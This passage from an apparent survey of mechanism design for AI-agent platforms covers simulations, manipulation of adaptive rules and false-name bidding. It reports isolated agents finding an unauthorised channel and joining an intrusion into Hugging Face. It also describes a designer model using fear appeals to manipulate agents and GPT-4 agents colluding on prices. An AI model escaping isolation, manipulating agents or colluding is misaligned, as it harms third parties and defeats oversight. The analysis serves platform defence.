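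In a run with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Welfare rose sharply when a new planner happened to choose a very good tax schedule and drifted when it chose a poor one. The researchers conclude that elections can outperform a fixed optimal tax when preferences differ. One run is weak evidence for this, because replacing the planner so often also meant trying more schedules. A designer could try as many schedules without elections and keep the best.

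### Rules written in words

A language-model designer can also tell the agents something without changing their payoffs. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2025) tests a designer that can add a statement to one or both players' prompts, or change how many rounds of messages the players exchange. The designer and the players all run on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The designer sees both players' prompts, including their private information, and has instructions to change nothing unless necessary.

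The most informative test was the game of Chicken. Each player chooses Stay or Swerve, and both get the worst result if both stay. Each does best by staying while the other swerves, so there are two equilibria without randomisation. The players had instructions to reach one of these, but struggled to do so even after several rounds of messages. Adding a designer didn't solve the problem at first, but once the designer was fine-tuned, the players always reached an equilibrium. The fine-tuned designer's interventions were very small, and they also worked with players from separate training runs.

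The candidate rule is easy to check here because the researchers know the equilibria and can see whether the players reach one. In Chicken, a statement that A will stay and B will swerve can be enough, because if both players believe it, neither gains by doing anything else.

No statement can do the same in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Huh and Mohapatra report that a fine-tuned designer led two players to the outcome with the highest payoff for both, even though one of them had instructions to play the Nash equilibrium, which is to defect. That player set aside its own objective, which a self-interested agent from another operator would have no reason to do.

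This approach therefore helps agents choose between equilibria, but it can't replace a charge or a sanction when cooperation isn't an equilibrium. Huh and Mohapatra leave changes to the payoffs for future work. They fine-tuned the players, but a platform usually can't retrain other people's agents or edit their prompts. It could publish the same statement as a notice, but the agents might ignore it.

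### Searching for loopholes

Written rules often fail because an agent finds a case the author overlooked. Suppose a platform refunds any cancelled job. An agent could wait until its job is almost finished, copy the result and cancel. The platform could stop refunding jobs that have already started, but a later revision might accidentally reopen the loophole.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, propose automating this process with several language models. One writes the rules, and a second searches them for the most damaging attack. A simulation measures the harm. An optimiser model then explains why the attack worked, identifies the faulty clause and proposes an edit. The aim is to minimise

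L(M, φ*) + λ₁V₁(M) + λ₂V₂(M),

where M is the text of the rules, φ* is the strongest attack found and L is the loss it causes. V₁ measures how far the rules are from being incentive compatible, V₂ measures how far honest agents are from being willing to take part, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each. Ordinary numerical methods adjust any numbers in the rules, such as the size of a penalty.

The system also keeps an archive of past attacks. It accepts a new version only if each archived attack causes at most a small amount ε more loss than it did with the previous version. This resembles regression tests in software, which check that a change hasn't brought back an old bug.

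The archive doesn't prevent gradual deterioration, because the system compares each version only with the one before. If ε is 0.01, fifty revisions could raise the loss from an old attack by as much as 0.5. Comparing each new version with the best earlier one would avoid this. As with RegretNet's search for profitable lies, the loss from the worst attack found is only a lower bound on the worst possible loss. An operator with a stronger model than the platform's might find a more damaging attack.

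*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* offers only a plan for evaluating rule revision, though it reports experiments on other parts of the proposed network, such as reputation. The planned baselines are rules written by people and rules tuned by ordinary reinforcement learning.

### When a report influences its own payment

A platform may also want a language model to apply the rules. Suppose a customer wants to move a software system to new servers, and several agents offer plans. A single model could read the plans, choose a provider, decide later whether the work succeeded and set the payment. But a provider could then write its plan to influence both the choice and the later verdict on its work. For instance, it might describe the weakest results it expects as signs of success.

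In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) proposes separating the choice of provider from the verdict that determines an agent's payment. The customer may use every report to choose a provider, but the verdict must come from evidence outside that agent's own report, such as hidden tests, later audits or other agents' reports. Using separate prompts for the two decisions isn't enough if the model giving the verdict still receives the provider's report or a summary based on it.

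In practice some influence may remain. Della Penna measures this *leakage*, ε, by comparing the actual verdict with a clean one that the agent's report can't affect directly. If the clean evaluator would approve the work with probability 50% and the actual one approves it with probability 55%, ε is 0.05. Honest reporting remains each agent's best choice, provided the others are honest, if

γ > D + 2Lε.

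Here γ is how much more an honest report earns than any dishonest one under the clean verdict, L is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payment, and D is the most an agent could gain, apart from the payment, by influencing the customer's choice. The factor of 2 arises because leakage can both reduce the payment for an honest report and raise the payment for a dishonest one.

Suppose payments range from 0 to 100 and ε is 0.05. Leakage can then cost an honest agent 5 and earn a dishonest agent 5, so 2Lε is 10. If winning the contract is worth another 20 to the provider, γ must exceed 30.

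Higher payments help only if the verdict is clean enough. Multiplying all payments by c also multiplies γ and L by c, but leaves D unchanged. With γ = 15, the condition becomes 15c > 20 + 10c, which holds only if payments are more than four times as high. With γ = 8, no multiplier satisfies the condition, and in the worst case higher payments only increase the profit from manipulation.

Alternatively, the platform can audit jobs at random. If it uses the clean verdict with probability p, the leakage falls to (1 − p)ε. With γ = 26, D = 20 and 2Lε = 10, auditing slightly more than 40% of the jobs is enough. The agents must not be able to predict or influence which jobs the platform audits.

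### Large crowds and shared verdicts

The separation matters more in a large population. Della Penna gives an example with two hidden yes-or-no facts, each observed by k agents who are each right with probability q. A shared record takes the majority answer on each fact and combines the two. If the platform pays everyone according to this record and the true outcome, an agent's honest report affects its pay only when it tips the majority.

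With q = 0.7 and payments between 0 and 100, an honest report earns at most 3.1 more than a false one when k = 21, and at most about 0.0013 more when k = 101. In a large market, an agent has no reason to lie because it has little influence on the price. Here, an agent's weak influence also removes its reason to tell the truth, as in Azevedo and Budish's example of a single vote among a million.

The platform can instead pay each agent for agreeing with the majority of the other agents who observed the same fact. If the others are honest, the advantage of honesty then approaches 40 as the crowd grows. This is a form of peer prediction, so agents can gain by all giving the same answer, as under the payments of Han and colleagues. An operator with several accounts could also use one to support another. Della Penna acknowledges that separation doesn't solve collusion or multiple identities.

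Detecting leakage is easier than proving that there is little of it. The platform can vary an agent's report while holding everything else fixed and check whether the verdict changes, but no feasible number of tests covers everything an agent might write. Della Penna therefore suggests adding randomness to the evaluator to limit the effect of any report. If no change to a report can alter the probability of any verdict by more than a factor of 1.05, the leakage is at most about 0.048. The added noise also makes the verdict less informative, which reduces γ.

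These results are theoretical. Della Penna suggests experiments to measure leakage in language models but doesn't run them. The results also concern only whether the report influences the verdict, so a model that no agent can influence may still judge the work badly.

### Forbidding manipulation by the designer

A language model that designs the rules can itself manipulate the agents. If it is scored on how much they cooperate, frightening them may raise its score more than changing their incentives would. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) simulates such a designer and a set of limits on what it may do.

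The designer runs on Llama-3.3-70B and sends persuasive messages to a network of 80 agents, in which a few hubs have many connections. Every ten steps, the program assembles six candidate messages, and most of them deliberately break the limits. The researchers compared three ways of choosing between them:

- **Unconstrained.** The program picks the message that it expects to produce the most cooperation.
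- **Hard limits.** The program rejects appeals to fear, exaggerated or misleading claims, and messages above a maximum intensity. It then picks the most intense message that remains.
- **Full governance.** The program applies the same limits, but also weighs expected cooperation against the risk of manipulation. It weakens the chosen message and makes its effect fade faster.

| | Unconstrained | Hard limits | Full governance |
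|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.873 | 0.802 | 0.770 |
| Autonomy | 0.867 | 0.960 | 0.985 |
| Integrity of information | 0.959 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Fairness between hubs and others | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Combined score | 0.645 | 0.733 | 0.741 |

Hard limits therefore reduced cooperation by about 7 percentage points, and the additional measures reduced it by another 3. The unconstrained designer aimed all ten of its messages at the hubs. Full governance reduced the difference in exposure between hubs and other agents by more than 60%.

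Each of the 80 agents follows a formula rather than running on a language model, and its probability of cooperating rises with its exposure to messages. For an agent with the average initial disposition and susceptibility, the probability is about 65% with no exposure and 77% at the average exposure under the unconstrained designer. The formula doesn't let agents recognise an exaggerated claim and stop trusting the designer. If real agents did, forbidding such claims might reduce cooperation less or even increase it.

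The combined score multiplies the other four measures, so the ranking depends on how de Curtò and de Zarzà define them. Autonomy is 1 minus 0.18 times the average product of exposure and susceptibility. Stronger messages therefore reduce autonomy by definition, so the experiment can't show independently that they harm it. Halving the 0.18 would put hard limits slightly ahead of full governance, at about 0.749 versus 0.747. The unconstrained designer would still come last, at about 0.69.

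A real platform would have to enforce such limits on unlabelled messages. In the simulation, each candidate is a structured record of its theme, type of claim and intensity, so a simple check can reject an appeal to fear. With ordinary text, another model would have to decide what counts as an appeal to fear or an exaggeration, and the designer could learn to write messages that get past it.

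## Simulation at scale and its gap to deployment

To test a rule on language-model agents, a designer has to run the agents. In *LLM Economist*, evaluating a single tax schedule on 100 workers took 12,800 model replies. Platforms may have millions of agents, so researchers have looked for ways to simulate large populations with fewer or cheaper replies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a trade-off among computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each agent's behaviour.

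### One model call per agent

A simulation takes about TNR/P seconds if N agents each make one model call in each of R rounds, each call takes T seconds, and P calls can run at once. This formula comes from *Shachi* (2025), a framework for such simulations. With 1,000 agents, 10 rounds, 5 seconds per call and 100 simultaneous calls, a run takes 500 seconds. With 1,000 simultaneous calls, it takes 50 seconds, but the designer still pays for 10,000 calls. In a test of a simulated stock market with GPT-5, increasing the number of agents from 50 to 500 lengthened the run only from about 8 minutes to about 9.

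In *A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents with Realistic Environments*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025) simulated 30,000 city residents with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 24 GPUs. Each resident made about one model call per round. A round covered 300 simulated seconds and took 252 seconds to compute, so a simulated day would take about 20 hours and 8.6 million calls.

At that speed, a designer could evaluate one tax schedule on 30,000 workers over 128 steps in about nine hours. To estimate how welfare responds to each of seven tax rates, the designer would perturb each rate in turn, using two runs per rate. Those runs would take more than five days and inform only one change to the schedule.

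*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) ran the same simulator through a commercial model service. The tests ran between 5 and 7 in the morning, when the service was quiet, but a round with 10,000 agents still took 459 seconds in the best configuration and 5,681 in the worst.

Better scheduling can speed up simulations. *AI Metropolis* (2024) lets agents' calls run out of order instead of making every agent wait at the end of each step, which made a simulation of 1,000 agents 3.94 times as fast. The gain would probably be smaller in a market where all agents respond to one price, because each agent's next decision then depends on every other agent's. *OpenCity* (2024) simulates 10,000 agents and reports a 600-fold gain in efficiency from scheduling requests and grouping prompts.

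*CityReal* (August 2026), a city simulator, reports that costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of agents, at GPT-5.4-mini prices. Adjusting the agents to match a target population adds a one-time cost of about $248. The paper treats this adjustment as reusable across scenarios, which assumes that agents tuned under one set of rules will respond correctly to another.

### What a million agents can mean

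*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated a social network with a million users running on Llama-3-8B. The experiment covered 60 steps of three minutes each and took up to a week on 24 GPUs. An ordinary user had a 1% chance of being active in each step, so only about 10,000 users acted at once and about 55% never acted at all. This low activity may be realistic for a social network, but software agents that watch prices constantly would act far more often.

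The researchers checked the simulator against 198 real cases of news spreading on Twitter, each involving 100 to 700 users. The simulated curves were off by about 30%, and messages passed along shorter chains than in reality. When a Reddit comment started with one dislike, the agents tended to add more, while people were more likely to push the score back up.

Comparisons with people matter less if the real population will consist of AI agents, because the designer can then run the same models as the operators. But large simulations mostly use small or cheap models, while operators may choose the strongest model they can afford and add tools and instructions that the designer never sees.

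Large tests can still reveal effects that small ones miss. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, an initial dislike had no visible effect on how agents responded to false posts when there were 100 agents, but a clear effect when there were 10,000.

Other large numbers mainly describe the simulated environment. An agent in AgentSociety had about 492 interactions a day, but 95% were requests for information about the city, and only 9 were messages to other agents. *CitySim* (2025) reports that its running time per step rises only modestly up to a million agents. That test used queries to the simulated city, so it gives little evidence of how much computation a million agents' decisions would require.

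*MobileCity* (2025) reduces the text the model has to generate by restricting what agents can do. A program lists the feasible actions, and the model replies with the number of its choice. When two agents meet, they exchange selected memories instead of talking. Agents restricted this way can't find a loophole that depends on an action the programmer didn't list.

Real agents can act outside the limits set for them. In July 2026, OpenAI ran security tests on about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recounts that the agents found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

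### A few archetypes for millions of agents

Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, avoid most of the calls by querying the model about types of agent instead of individuals. They call these types *archetypes*. If only age and gender matter, for example, each combination of the two is an archetype. The method has three steps:

1. Assign every agent to an archetype.
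2. Ask the model several times what an agent of each archetype would do, and use the share of "yes" answers as the probability of each action.
3. Draw each agent's action at random with its archetype's probability, so that agents of the same type can still act differently.

With K archetypes and A actions, this takes K × A queries per step, each repeated enough times to estimate a probability. The test case was New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 8.4 million agents. The prompt includes a resident's age, gender, location and income, the number of new cases, the length of the pandemic and any stimulus payment received, followed by questions about whether the resident would isolate at home and whether they would work. With 100 archetypes and 50 repetitions, these two questions would take 10,000 calls per step instead of 16.8 million.

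But all agents in an archetype share its errors, so the errors don't average out within it. If the true probability is 50%, an estimate from 50 answers is typically off by about 7 percentage points, and that error would apply to all 84,000 agents in an average archetype. Archetypes also leave out the unusual agent that finds a better strategy than the rest of its type.

Chopra and colleagues fitted their simulation to real data on infections and unemployment. They report that archetypes combine scale and adaptive behaviour better than individual language-model agents, which are limited to smaller populations, or simple hand-written rules. A good fit to past data is weaker evidence about the effects of a new policy. For example, if the simulated residents are too willing to stay at home, a higher estimate of how infectious the virus is can offset the error, so it may go unnoticed until the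 policy changes.

*Large Population Models* (2025) develops the approach behind the underlying software, AgentTorch. It claims speed-ups of 600 times for simulation and 3,000 times for fitting to data. The simulation is differentiable, so a designer could use the gradient methods described earlier. The designer would first need to know how the model's answers change with the rule, for instance by querying the model for each archetype at several levels of a charge.

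### Small policies on graphics processors

Agents that don't use a language model need even less computation. A graphics processor can apply one small neural network or one simple rule to many agents at once. Salesforce's WarpDrive does this with learned policies. Chopra and colleagues note that AgentTorch can simulate tens of millions of agents on consumer hardware when the agents follow simple rules.

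Small policies can't read a notice or interpret a clause, and their behavior comes only from training in the simulation. Researchers can at least check them against theory, as Zheng and colleagues did with the Saez formula, or train one agent to look for a profitable deviation, as Corecco and colleagues did.

A designer could combine these approaches by searching for rules with small policies, checking the promising ones on archetypes, and running full language-model agents only on the last few candidates.

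### Simulating a population and optimising a rule for it

The largest of these simulations study behaviour under given rules. The populations for which researchers have optimised a rule agent by agent are much smaller:

| Work | Largest population simulated | How agents choose | Population used to optimise a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chopra and colleagues | 8.4 million | Language-model archetypes | None; the researchers fitted the model to past data |
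| Yang and colleagues | 1 million | Language model, with few users active at a time | None |
| Piao and colleagues | 10,000 | Language model | None automatically; people designed campaigns for 200 agents |
| *LLM Economist* | 100 | Language model | 100 |
| Zheng and colleagues, Gather-Trade-Build | 10 | Small neural network | 10 |
| Corecco and colleagues | A distribution, for any number of similar agents | Computed strategy | The same distribution |

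In the experiment with 200 agents, six research teams each designed a campaign to make residents of a simulated Beijing drive less. Each team had a budget of 100,000; a poster cost 1,000, a city-wide announcement cost 10,000, and a limited number of conversations were free. All six campaigns reduced emissions, and those that appealed to residents' own moral commitments generally did better than those that relied on social expectations. The experiment compared six hand-made policies on a population 2% of the simulator's tested size.

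Where Piao and colleagues report a population size for the other social experiments in AgentSociety, it ranges from hundreds of agents to 1,000. In the largest experiment, the share of simulated residents who travelled fell from 70–90% to about 30% when a hurricane arrived. The daily pattern resembled real mobility data, with some differences in size and timing at the peak.

### When agents discount the charge

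Suppose the designer in the server example finds the charge of 1/2 by simulating agents that weigh a unit of money the same as a unit of delay, but the real agents give money only half as much weight as delay, perhaps because their instructions stress speed. With a charge p, the real agents spread out until x + p/2 = 1, so the charge of 1/2 gives x = 0.75 and an average delay of 0.75² − 0.75 + 1 = 0.8125.

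The externality-based update does better, even though it doesn't account for the discount. It stops when p = x, and combining this with x + p/2 = 1 gives x = 2/3 and an average delay of 0.778. The delay remains above the minimum of 0.75, which requires a charge of 1, because the update sets the charge equal to the harm while the agents respond to only half of the charge.

The error can also go the other way:

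| Weight agents give the charge | Delay with a fixed charge of 1/2 | Delay with the externality-based update | Charge needed for the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8125 | 0.778 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.778 | 0.25 |

With a weight of 2, the fixed charge drives everyone off the fast server, and the delay is as long as with no charge.

The designer can detect from the load that agents discount the charge. At x = 0.75, a user of the fast server faces a delay of 0.75 and a charge of 0.5, a total of 1.25, compared with 1 on the slow server. Agents that gave the charge full weight would switch to the slow server. If all agents are alike, the weight they give the charge is (1 − x)/p = 0.25/0.5 = 1/2, so the right charge is 1.

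Knowing the average weight isn't enough if agents differ. Suppose half of them ignore the charge and the other half give it full weight. The average weight is again 1/2, but the original charge now works perfectly, because the agents that ignore it use the fast server and the others use the slow one.

Before the charge exists, every agent uses the fast server whatever weight it would give to money, so none of this is visible in the platform's past data. A simulator can therefore match that data exactly and still predict the wrong response to the charge. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, the argument that patterns observed under one policy may not hold under another.

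The designer can prepare for the worst response within a plausible set instead of relying on one estimate. Han and colleagues design payments this way for agents' beliefs. If the weight is between 1/2 and 1, the safest fixed charge is 2/3, which produces a delay of 0.778 at both ends of the range and less in between. If the agents give the charge full weight, that delay is 0.028 higher than under the best charge. The externality-based update has the same worst case but matches the best charge at full weight, so adapting is better here than preparing for the worst. Neither guarantee covers weights outside the range.

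### New agents and new models

A rule can also stop working because operators change their agents. In Chupilkin's market experiment, every model traded under every rule, so the results give an idea of how large the loss could be.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 realised 81.4% of the possible gains under the continuous double auction and 63.8% under the call market, so a designer who tested only that model would choose the double auction. If the operators then switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the double auction would realise 35.2%, while the call market would have realised 100%. With GPT-5, the double auction would realise only 9 percentage points less than the call market. Each figure comes from ten simulated markets with models from 2025, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but they show that the best rule can depend on the model.

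This suggests two tests. The designer can tune a rule on some types of agent and evaluate it on held-out types, including agents with different instructions, budgets and tools. It can also replace the model behind all the agents and check whether the rules still rank in the same order. *LLM Economist* evaluated its tax schedules with workers running on the same model it had used to find them, so its results don't show whether the schedules would work with another model.

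Held-out tests are harder when the strongest models are too expensive to run in large numbers. Schmidt Sciences asks researchers to study whether smaller models trained to imitate frontier agents can stand in for them faithfully. The smaller models should imitate how frontier agents respond to rule changes as well as how they behave day to day.

### Landing in the wrong equilibrium

A simulation can predict every agent's response correctly and still reach a different equilibrium from the real platform if the two start from different states. In a version of the earlier stag hunt with a large population and random partners, everyone moves to Stag and gets 1 if more than half of the agents start with Stag. If fewer do, everyone moves to Hare and gets 1/2. A simulation that starts with 60% of agents playing Stag will therefore predict twice the welfare that agents get on a platform that starts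 with 40%.

In a small test, chance can also change the outcome. Suppose each agent independently has a 45% chance of starting with Stag. A million agents will almost certainly end up on Hare, but in a test with 100 agents, more than half will start with Stag about 13% of the time. A designer who sees one of those runs could approve the rule.

It is therefore safer to repeat the simulation from many starting points and report the worst result along with the average. If the result depends on the starting point, the designer can support the better equilibrium at launch, for instance with the steering method's insurance payments.

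### Releasing a rule in stages

A staged release limits the damage from mistakes that the simulations missed, but how the designer divides the stages matters. Suppose a cautious platform first applies the charge of 1/2 to a random 10% of its agents. The other 90% stay on the fast server, so its delay is at least 0.9. Every charged agent then leaves, whether it gives the charge full weight or half. The designer can't tell the two cases apart from this trial, and the result suggests that applying the charge to everyone would empty the fast server.

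The problem is that charged and uncharged agents share the same servers. The platform could instead test the charge on a separate pair of servers where all users pay it, or start by charging everyone a small amount. With a charge of 0.1, if agents give the charge full weight, the share on the fast server falls to 0.9 and the average delay is 0.91. If they give it half weight, the share falls to 0.95 and the average delay is about 0.95. A platform that expected a delay of 0.91 but measured about 0.95 would learn that agents underweight the charge while it was still small, and could pause before raising it.

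Experience from such releases could also improve the simulators. Schmidt Sciences wants methods for building testbeds with data from real deployments, and testbeds that show the conditions under which their conclusions hold. It calls the lack of realistic, reproducible testbeds a bottleneck for empirical research on agents with different owners.

### What the objective leaves out

A rule can do harm even when every prediction is correct, if the designer's measure of welfare omits something important. In Chupilkin's results, for example, markets where sellers posted prices and markets where buyers did so realised almost the same share of the possible gains, 66.5% and 66.2%. But buyers received 83.7% of the realised gains when sellers posted prices and only 14.3% when buyers did. A designer that maximised total gains would rate the two rules almost equally because it would ignore how the gains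 were divided.

The choice of measure can also decide whether a charge seems worthwhile. In the server example, a charge of 1/2 reduces the average delay from 1 to 0.75. A designer who wanted to shorten the longest delay would have no reason to add the charge, because someone waits 1 under every split. If the measure counts money as well as delay, the charge combined with an equal refund reduces the worst burden from 1 to 0.75.

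Poor records can also distort a reasonable measure. If a platform records delays only for completed jobs, a high charge that makes agents abandon slow jobs will appear to improve the service.

### Who chooses the objective

In this field's experiments, researchers define the welfare measure themselves. On a live platform, the choice of measure would affect operators, their users and people who have no account there. Törnberg argues that humans must keep authority over the purposes of AI populations and the risks they may take, and that whoever holds this authority must answer to those affected. Within those limits, agents can pursue their tasks without human approval for each decision.

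Törnberg draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who distinguished three levels of rules. In the server example, operational rules would include the current charge, which a program could adjust every minute. Collective-choice rules would govern how people set the objective, such as whether urgent jobs count double. Constitutional rules would determine who may take part in that decision and how they can change it. Designers could then let an adaptive mechanism vary the charge widely without letting it change the objective.

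This division can't rest on simulation results alone. Experiments can measure whether a population keeps to a stated objective, but Törnberg points out that they cannot determine whether the objective is legitimate. He also wants researchers to measure what a population achieves separately from whether it respects the limits humans set, because a rule could raise output while weakening accountability. And since operators can copy or replace their agents, he wants identifiable people or organisations to be responsible.

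Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an online scientific journal for AI research agents. It publishes its rules in a machine-readable constitution with numbered versions and keeps a public log of activities and decisions. A platform that recorded its welfare measure in the same way would at least let users see when somebody changed it.

This doesn't settle who should decide. Törnberg refers to the philosopher Philip Kitcher's idea that priorities should reflect informed deliberation about society's needs, but leaves open how such deliberation would work on a commercial platform. A cloud provider could satisfy the demand for human authority by letting its executives choose the objective, but it would be much harder to make them accountable to a user in another country whose agent now waits longer.

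## How agents and their operators game the mechanism

A designer with a legitimate objective still depends on what agents do and report, and operators can exploit that. They can misbehave now to get better rules later, register false identities, collude, or use actions that the rules don't cover.

### Refusing now to pay less later

An adaptive mechanism responds to behaviour, so an agent may behave misleadingly to influence it. Suppose a service is worth 0.6 to every agent and costs 0.5 in the first round. The platform takes refusals as a sign that its price is too high, and sets the second-round price at 0.75 − 0.5r, where r is the share of agents that refused to buy.

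If there is only one agent and it buys in the first round, it gains 0.1. The price then rises to 0.75, which is more than the service is worth to the agent, so the agent gains nothing in the second round. If the agent refuses in the first round, the second-round price is 0.25 and it gains 0.35.

One agent among a thousand can't profit in this way. If the others buy, its refusal lowers the second-round price only from 0.75 to 0.7495, which is still too high, so it gives up 0.1 and gains nothing. If the others refuse, it does better by buying in the first round, because that raises the second-round price by only 0.0005.

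An operator that runs a share s of the agents gains more by having them all refuse in the first round than by having them buy, if s is above one half. When the other agents buy, the second-round price is 0.75 − 0.5s, and each of the operator's agents gains 0.5s − 0.15, compared with 0.1 from buying in the first round. With s = 0.6, for example, the price falls to 0.45 and each of the operator's agents gains 0.15.

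Whether this does harm depends on why the platform wanted to raise the price. If supplying the service costs 0.7 in the second round, the platform loses 0.25 on each sale at 0.45, and each sale wastes 0.1 overall because the service is worth only 0.6 to the buyer.

The share s needed to make refusing profitable is smaller if the new price lasts longer. If it lasts m rounds, s must exceed 0.3 + 0.2/m, which is 32% for ten rounds. Revising a price less often gives agents time to settle, but it also makes each manipulation more valuable.

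The platform could respond less strongly to refusals. If it sets the second-round price at 0.75 − 0.25r, the price never falls below 0.5, so an agent can't gain more by refusing than the 0.1 it gives up. But this rule also won't lower the price below 0.5 when refusals are honest. If the service is worth only 0.4 to everyone, all agents refuse at 0.5. The original rule then lowers the price to 0.25 and everyone buys, while the weaker rule leaves it at 0.5 and nobody does.

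The platform could also base each operator's price only on what the other operators did, much as GemNet bases a bidder's menu on the other bidders' reports. An operator's own refusals then can't lower its price. This doesn't work when there is only one operator, and it requires the platform to know which agents have the same operator.

### Emptying a block to lower Ethereum's fee

Ethereum's base fee falls by an eighth after an empty block, and a block's producer decides what goes into it. *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (Azouvi, Goren and colleagues, 2023) shows how a producer with less than half of the network's power can profit by manipulating the fee.

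Suppose the base fee is 100 per unit of gas and users add a tip of 4. The network destroys the base fee, so an honest producer earns 4 per unit. An attacker leaves its block empty, which earns nothing but lowers the base fee to 87.5. If the attacker also produces the next block, it fills that block exactly to the target size, which keeps the fee low. Users who would have paid 104 now offer 102, and 14.5 of that goes to the producer.

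The network picks each producer at random, in proportion to the currency it has locked up as a stake. Over an unbroken run of its own blocks, an attacker earns 14.5 on every block except the first, while an honest producer earns 4 on every block. If p is the probability that the same producer also gets the next block, the attack pays when 14.5p > 4, or when p is above about 28%. For a base fee b and a tip t, of which users keep a share a as their saving, the condition is

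p > t / (b/8 + (1 − a)t).

At the time, one entity held more than 30% of the total stake.

Producers also knew their turns at least 32 blocks in advance, so an attacker could wait until it had two blocks in a row instead of gambling. It would then earn 0 + 14.5 instead of 4 + 4. With these numbers, the attack is profitable for a producer of any size, although one with 1% of the stake has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting any given pair of consecutive blocks.

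Azouvi and colleagues found that a second producer may prefer to keep the fee low, even without an agreement with the attacker, although Ethereum's developers had expected other producers to undo the attack by filling their blocks, which pushes the fee back up. If the attacker has 30% of the stake and a full block would earn only 20% more than one at the target size, a producer with slightly more than 21% of the stake does better by joining the attack. If a full block would earn much more than 20% extra, the producer does better by filling it.

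A user with many transactions can also start the attack by bribing a producer of any size to leave a block empty, then paying the lower fee in the next block. At the fee and tip above, this is worthwhile for a user whose transactions fill about a third of a target-sized block, provided other users don't raise their tips in response.

Halving the fee's step to a sixteenth would roughly double the stake an attacker needs, but the fee would respond more slowly to real changes in demand. Averaging the last two block sizes makes the problem worse, because the empty block then holds the fee down for longer. Azouvi and colleagues instead propose a weighted average in which each block's weight is a fixed fraction of the next block's. If that fraction is one half, the fee takes seven full blocks to double instead of six, and if it is three quarters, the fee takes nine.

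In the simulations, this made the attack much harder to profit from but didn't rule it out. The evidence comes from a model with steady demand, not from attacks observed on Ethereum. The attack also depends on users noticing the lower fee and adjusting their bids, which favours sophisticated users over those who bid in the ordinary way.

### One operator posing as several

The platform can limit an operator's influence only if it knows which accounts the operator controls. Makoto Yokoo and colleagues studied internet auctions where the auctioneer doesn't know which bidders are the same person, and called bids under invented identities *false-name bids*.

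The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. It charges each agent the amount by which its presence reduces the total value the others receive. Suppose two items are for sale, and a rival bids 10 for the pair and nothing for either item alone. An honest bidder that values the pair at 12 wins both. Without that bidder, the rival would have received a value of 10, so the honest bidder pays 10 and gains 2.

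Now suppose the same bidder registers two accounts, and each bids 10 for a different item. The two bids add up to 20, so both accounts win. Without the first account, the others can get at most 10, either from the rival or from the second account. With it, they also get 10, all from the second account. The first account therefore pays nothing, and by the same reasoning neither does the second. The bidder gets both items for free and gains 12.

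The trick can also allocate the items inefficiently, since a bidder that values the pair at only 3 could use it to beat the rival that values the pair at 10. The rule is still incentive compatible for each account, but not for an operator that can open several.

The platform can't fix this by looking at the bids alone. Two unrelated operators might each truly value one item at 10, and their bids would be identical to the false ones. Any rule that makes the cheat pay more for those bids makes the honest pair pay more too.

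With identity checks, a platform could treat all of an operator's bids as one and charge 10 to the bidder in the example. But checks slow registration and require operators to disclose who they are. They also miss an operator that pays other people to register for it.

In the server example with 1,000 agents, if 500 pay the charge of 1/2, the platform collects 250 and refunds 0.25 to each agent. An operator that registers 1,000 idle accounts reduces the refund to 0.125 per account and collects 125 through them, half of the total. A deposit makes each extra account more expensive.

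A fee of 0.25 per account in each round would remove the reason to create false accounts, but it would take the whole refund away from honest agents. A deposit that the platform keeps only if it detects a false account costs honest agents less. If the platform detects 1% of false accounts in each round, the deposit has to be above 25 to deter them. If it also wrongly accuses one honest agent in a thousand each round, honest agents lose an average of 0.025 per round, a tenth of their refund, and they can't use the deposit while the platform holds it.

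The platform can also cap an operator's influence on the rules. In the two-round pricing example, suppose refusals by any one operator can add at most 0.3 to r. If the others buy, the operator can't bring the second-round price below 0.6, so it never gains by refusing, however long that price lasts. A limit on each account wouldn't help, because the operator could open more accounts.

A cap also makes the platform ignore part of the real demand. Suppose one operator runs 80% of the agents and the service is worth 0.4 to them. Without the cap, their honest refusals would lower the price to 0.35 and they would buy. With the cap, the price is 0.6, so they don't buy.

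Some rules give operators no reason to split their jobs across accounts. The server charge is the same for every job, so an operator pays the same total through one account as through a thousand. If the platform gave every account its first ten jobs free, operators could pay less by opening more accounts.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Operators can also gain by acting together, even when each has only one account. Competing sellers, for example, can all keep their prices high. If they agree on this in messages, a platform can look for the messages, but language models can reach high prices without sending any.

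Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in charge of competing firms for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

In this market, the one-round Nash equilibrium price is 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. The researchers tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs each. With instructions that included the fact that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, the average price over the last 50 rounds was about 1.69. With instructions that instead repeated the importance of profit, prices were higher, and total profit was close to the monopoly level. An operator could therefore cause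 collusion through wording that looks harmless.

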